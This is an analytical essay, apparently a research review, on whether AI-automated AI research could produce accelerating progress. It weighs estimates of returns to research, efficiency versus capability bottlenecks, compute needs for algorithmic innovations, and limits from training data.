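Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

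*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. It concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent a self-sustaining acceleration, but warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

### Efficiency and capability

Using a single return assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute, which is the compute used to run trained models.

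AI technology A advances by the same equation that Whitfill and colleagues use for software, with total research output R in place of experimental compute:

dA/dt ∝ R^λ A^(1−β)

As before, β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra research speeds up discovery. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ%. The last parameter, σ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With chips and human staff fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these returns exceed 1:

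r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency condition, r_E > 1, means that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the research that existing chips can supply. If this condition fails, AI may learn to do more tasks, but the same chips have to be shared among all of them, and the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to keep up as new ideas get harder to find.

The capability condition, r_C > 1, means that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the limit that human-only tasks place on research speed. With Tadepalli's central value for σ of 0.61, if AI can do half of all tasks, research can go at most about six times as fast as with humans alone, however cheap AI becomes. Research can keep accelerating only if AI keeps taking over more of the remaining tasks.

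He estimates both returns from past growth rates. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so r_E is ln 2.5 / ln 2.4, which comes to 1.07 with his unrounded figures. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much research a longer horizon automates. On his assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

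| Return | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations in which he varied the inputs within their plausible ranges. Progress accelerated in 49% of them. He stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat this figure as the probability of an acceleration. His finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

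Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

It matters this much because the central estimate is so close to 1 and the sources differ more than tenfold. Tadepalli averages four estimates and gives half the weight to the falling prices of open-weight models. Those prices alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36. The scale-invariant part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain would give 0.10, which is surely too low, because it leaves out better data and post-training and covers training models but not running them. But Zhu's market-wide price index implies a return of only about 0.6, and allowing for cheaper chips would lower it further.

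If efficiency is the bottleneck, a discovery that lets an existing model run on less compute does more for acceleration than one that lets it handle longer tasks. That raises the value of systems work on inference, and of small models that match larger ones. This conclusion depends on a model of acceleration that leaves out the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient, so it can't represent an acceleration driven by exceptional judgement.

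### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI systems already speed up research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, the loop is self-sustaining if each extra point raises research productivity by at least about 15%.

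Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% per point over 16 points. To reach the threshold, the speed-up would have to be nearly 12-fold.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge the present feedback too weak to sustain itself. They think even a fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, citing a METR survey in which technical workers reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the benefit of each extra point is rising, so the value for the newest models could be higher even though the average is below the threshold.

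They also warn that an acceleration could be narrow. AI systems might get much better at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, but make little progress on the economy's other tasks. The acceleration could also be brief. If agents improve only some parts of training, the neglected parts will come to account for most of the training cost, and progress will slow again.

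### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

The return to research depends on how fast software improves, and Ho argues that existing estimates get this wrong in two ways.

The first error makes the return look too low. Many of the estimates assume that software efficiency triples each year, while Ho's best guess is that it grows tenfold. He says the correction should raise the return several-fold. But if research inputs grow at the same rate, the return is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly gain, so the correction multiplies it by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1.

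That is still enough to change the conclusion about present feedback. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, it would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, which the estimated 9% would exceed. But research inputs may also have grown faster, so this doesn't establish that progress is already self-sustaining. If the true speed-up for engineers is twofold, the estimate falls to about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

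The other error makes the return look too high. Some measured software progress comes from gains that depend on scale, and these would stop if compute stopped growing. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that software progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant. This would halve r, which Forethought concedes "could very plausibly block" a software-driven acceleration.

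The factors of 2.1 and one half nearly cancel, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 would barely change. But the half is a guess. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the gain was about 20-fold for small models and 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023, so progress for small models was 37% as fast on a log scale. Using 37% instead of one half gives a corrected range of about 0.9 to 1.5. Neither calculation is conclusive, because researchers who knew that compute would stay fixed might look for different methods.

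Ho concludes that a software-driven acceleration is less likely than he used to think, but he doesn't rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version, in which software efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a year.

### How much compute research needs

Agents also need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute past innovations used. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

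Many of the 36 innovations Barnett examined needed surprisingly little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly the same as nanochat's $73 training run in January 2026. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run, though some of these did need many chips at once. Barnett estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, could still have developed about half of the innovations.

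However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, about three times as much as GPT-3's training.

The main objection is that the published experiments used only part of the compute needed to develop the innovations. Barnett leaves out failed ideas, earlier work and most of the later tests that showed an innovation still worked in large models. He also counts every innovation equally, so a compute limit that allows half of them might allow much more or much less than half of the total gain. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully.

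The Transformer's history suggests that a very valuable discovery can first be demonstrated with little compute, but AI agents with small compute budgets would still struggle to recognize the next such discovery.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for compute. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. With equal weights on experimental compute E and labour L, the kind of formula they fitted looks like this:

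R = [½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily labour replaces compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and if σ is near 0, researchers need both in fixed proportions.

Their two versions of the model give opposite answers. When they count all research compute, σ is 2.58. When they adjust for the size of the largest current models, because useful experiments may have to grow with them, σ is −0.10, which is effectively zero. If AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed, research output in the formula above rises about 35-fold with the first value and not at all with the second.

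Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, which seems reasonable because the answer depends so heavily on how one defines the compute that matters. Both versions could also be right for different kinds of research. Agents can test a data filter or a faster chip program without a frontier-scale run, so extra labour should help there. A new architecture may need large tests before anyone can trust it, so compute is more likely to be the bottleneck for that work.

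### Data beyond the human level

If better data drove much of past progress, an acceleration might stall once AI systems run out of good human-made data. Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it. Two other problems seem more serious than the amount of data, since researchers can reuse the same text in many experiments.

Past improvements in training data mostly drew on knowledge that people already had. Developers filtered out bad text and then paid experts for demonstrations. Once AI systems surpass the experts, they will have to produce better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking longer about each one or by setting themselves hard tasks with answers they can check.

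The other problem is that AI systems understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them. If an AI system invents a replacement for the Transformer, there will be no such writing about it at first. AI systems may then be worse at research on the new design than on the Transformer, until they can learn from fewer examples or generate enough of their own.

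Forethought argues that such handicaps apply about equally to every later step. If each step takes 50% longer, successive advances that would have taken 12, 10 and 8 months take 18, 15 and 12 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

The weak point is the assumption that all three advances would be slowed by the same percentage. If they took 20%, 50% and 100% longer, they would take 14.4, 15 and 16 months, and progress would no longer accelerate. This could happen if each improvement in data quality required much more computation than the last. Reinforcement learning has already produced better-than-human results in some areas, which supports Forethought's view that a human ceiling can be passed, but mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

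### What would change the ranking

The larger version of Patel and Han's experiment, suggested earlier, would also show whether data curation deserves its high ranking. If the 12-fold gain shrank to 2- or 3-fold, curation would rank below post-training even with compute fixed. If the gain stayed near 12-fold, agents could keep making large gains through unusually simple trial and error, at least until they ran out of text.

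Discoveries about post-training would probably matter most if models that train on AI-written environments also get better at work that no program can score. If the models improve only on tasks similar to those they trained on, developers would need a new set of environments for each kind of work, and the benefits would be much narrower.

A reliable way to predict large-scale performance from small runs would change the prospects for new architectures the most. Agents could use little compute to search for architectures with better scaling exponents. A new architecture might then be the most valuable discovery, even if compute stopped growing.

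Systems work would rank higher if experiments turned out to be the main bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because every saving would free chips for more experiments. It would also rank higher if the cost of running models were falling too slowly to meet Tadepalli's efficiency condition. Laboratories could help answer both questions. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly assigning amounts of labour and compute to research teams. As a much cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
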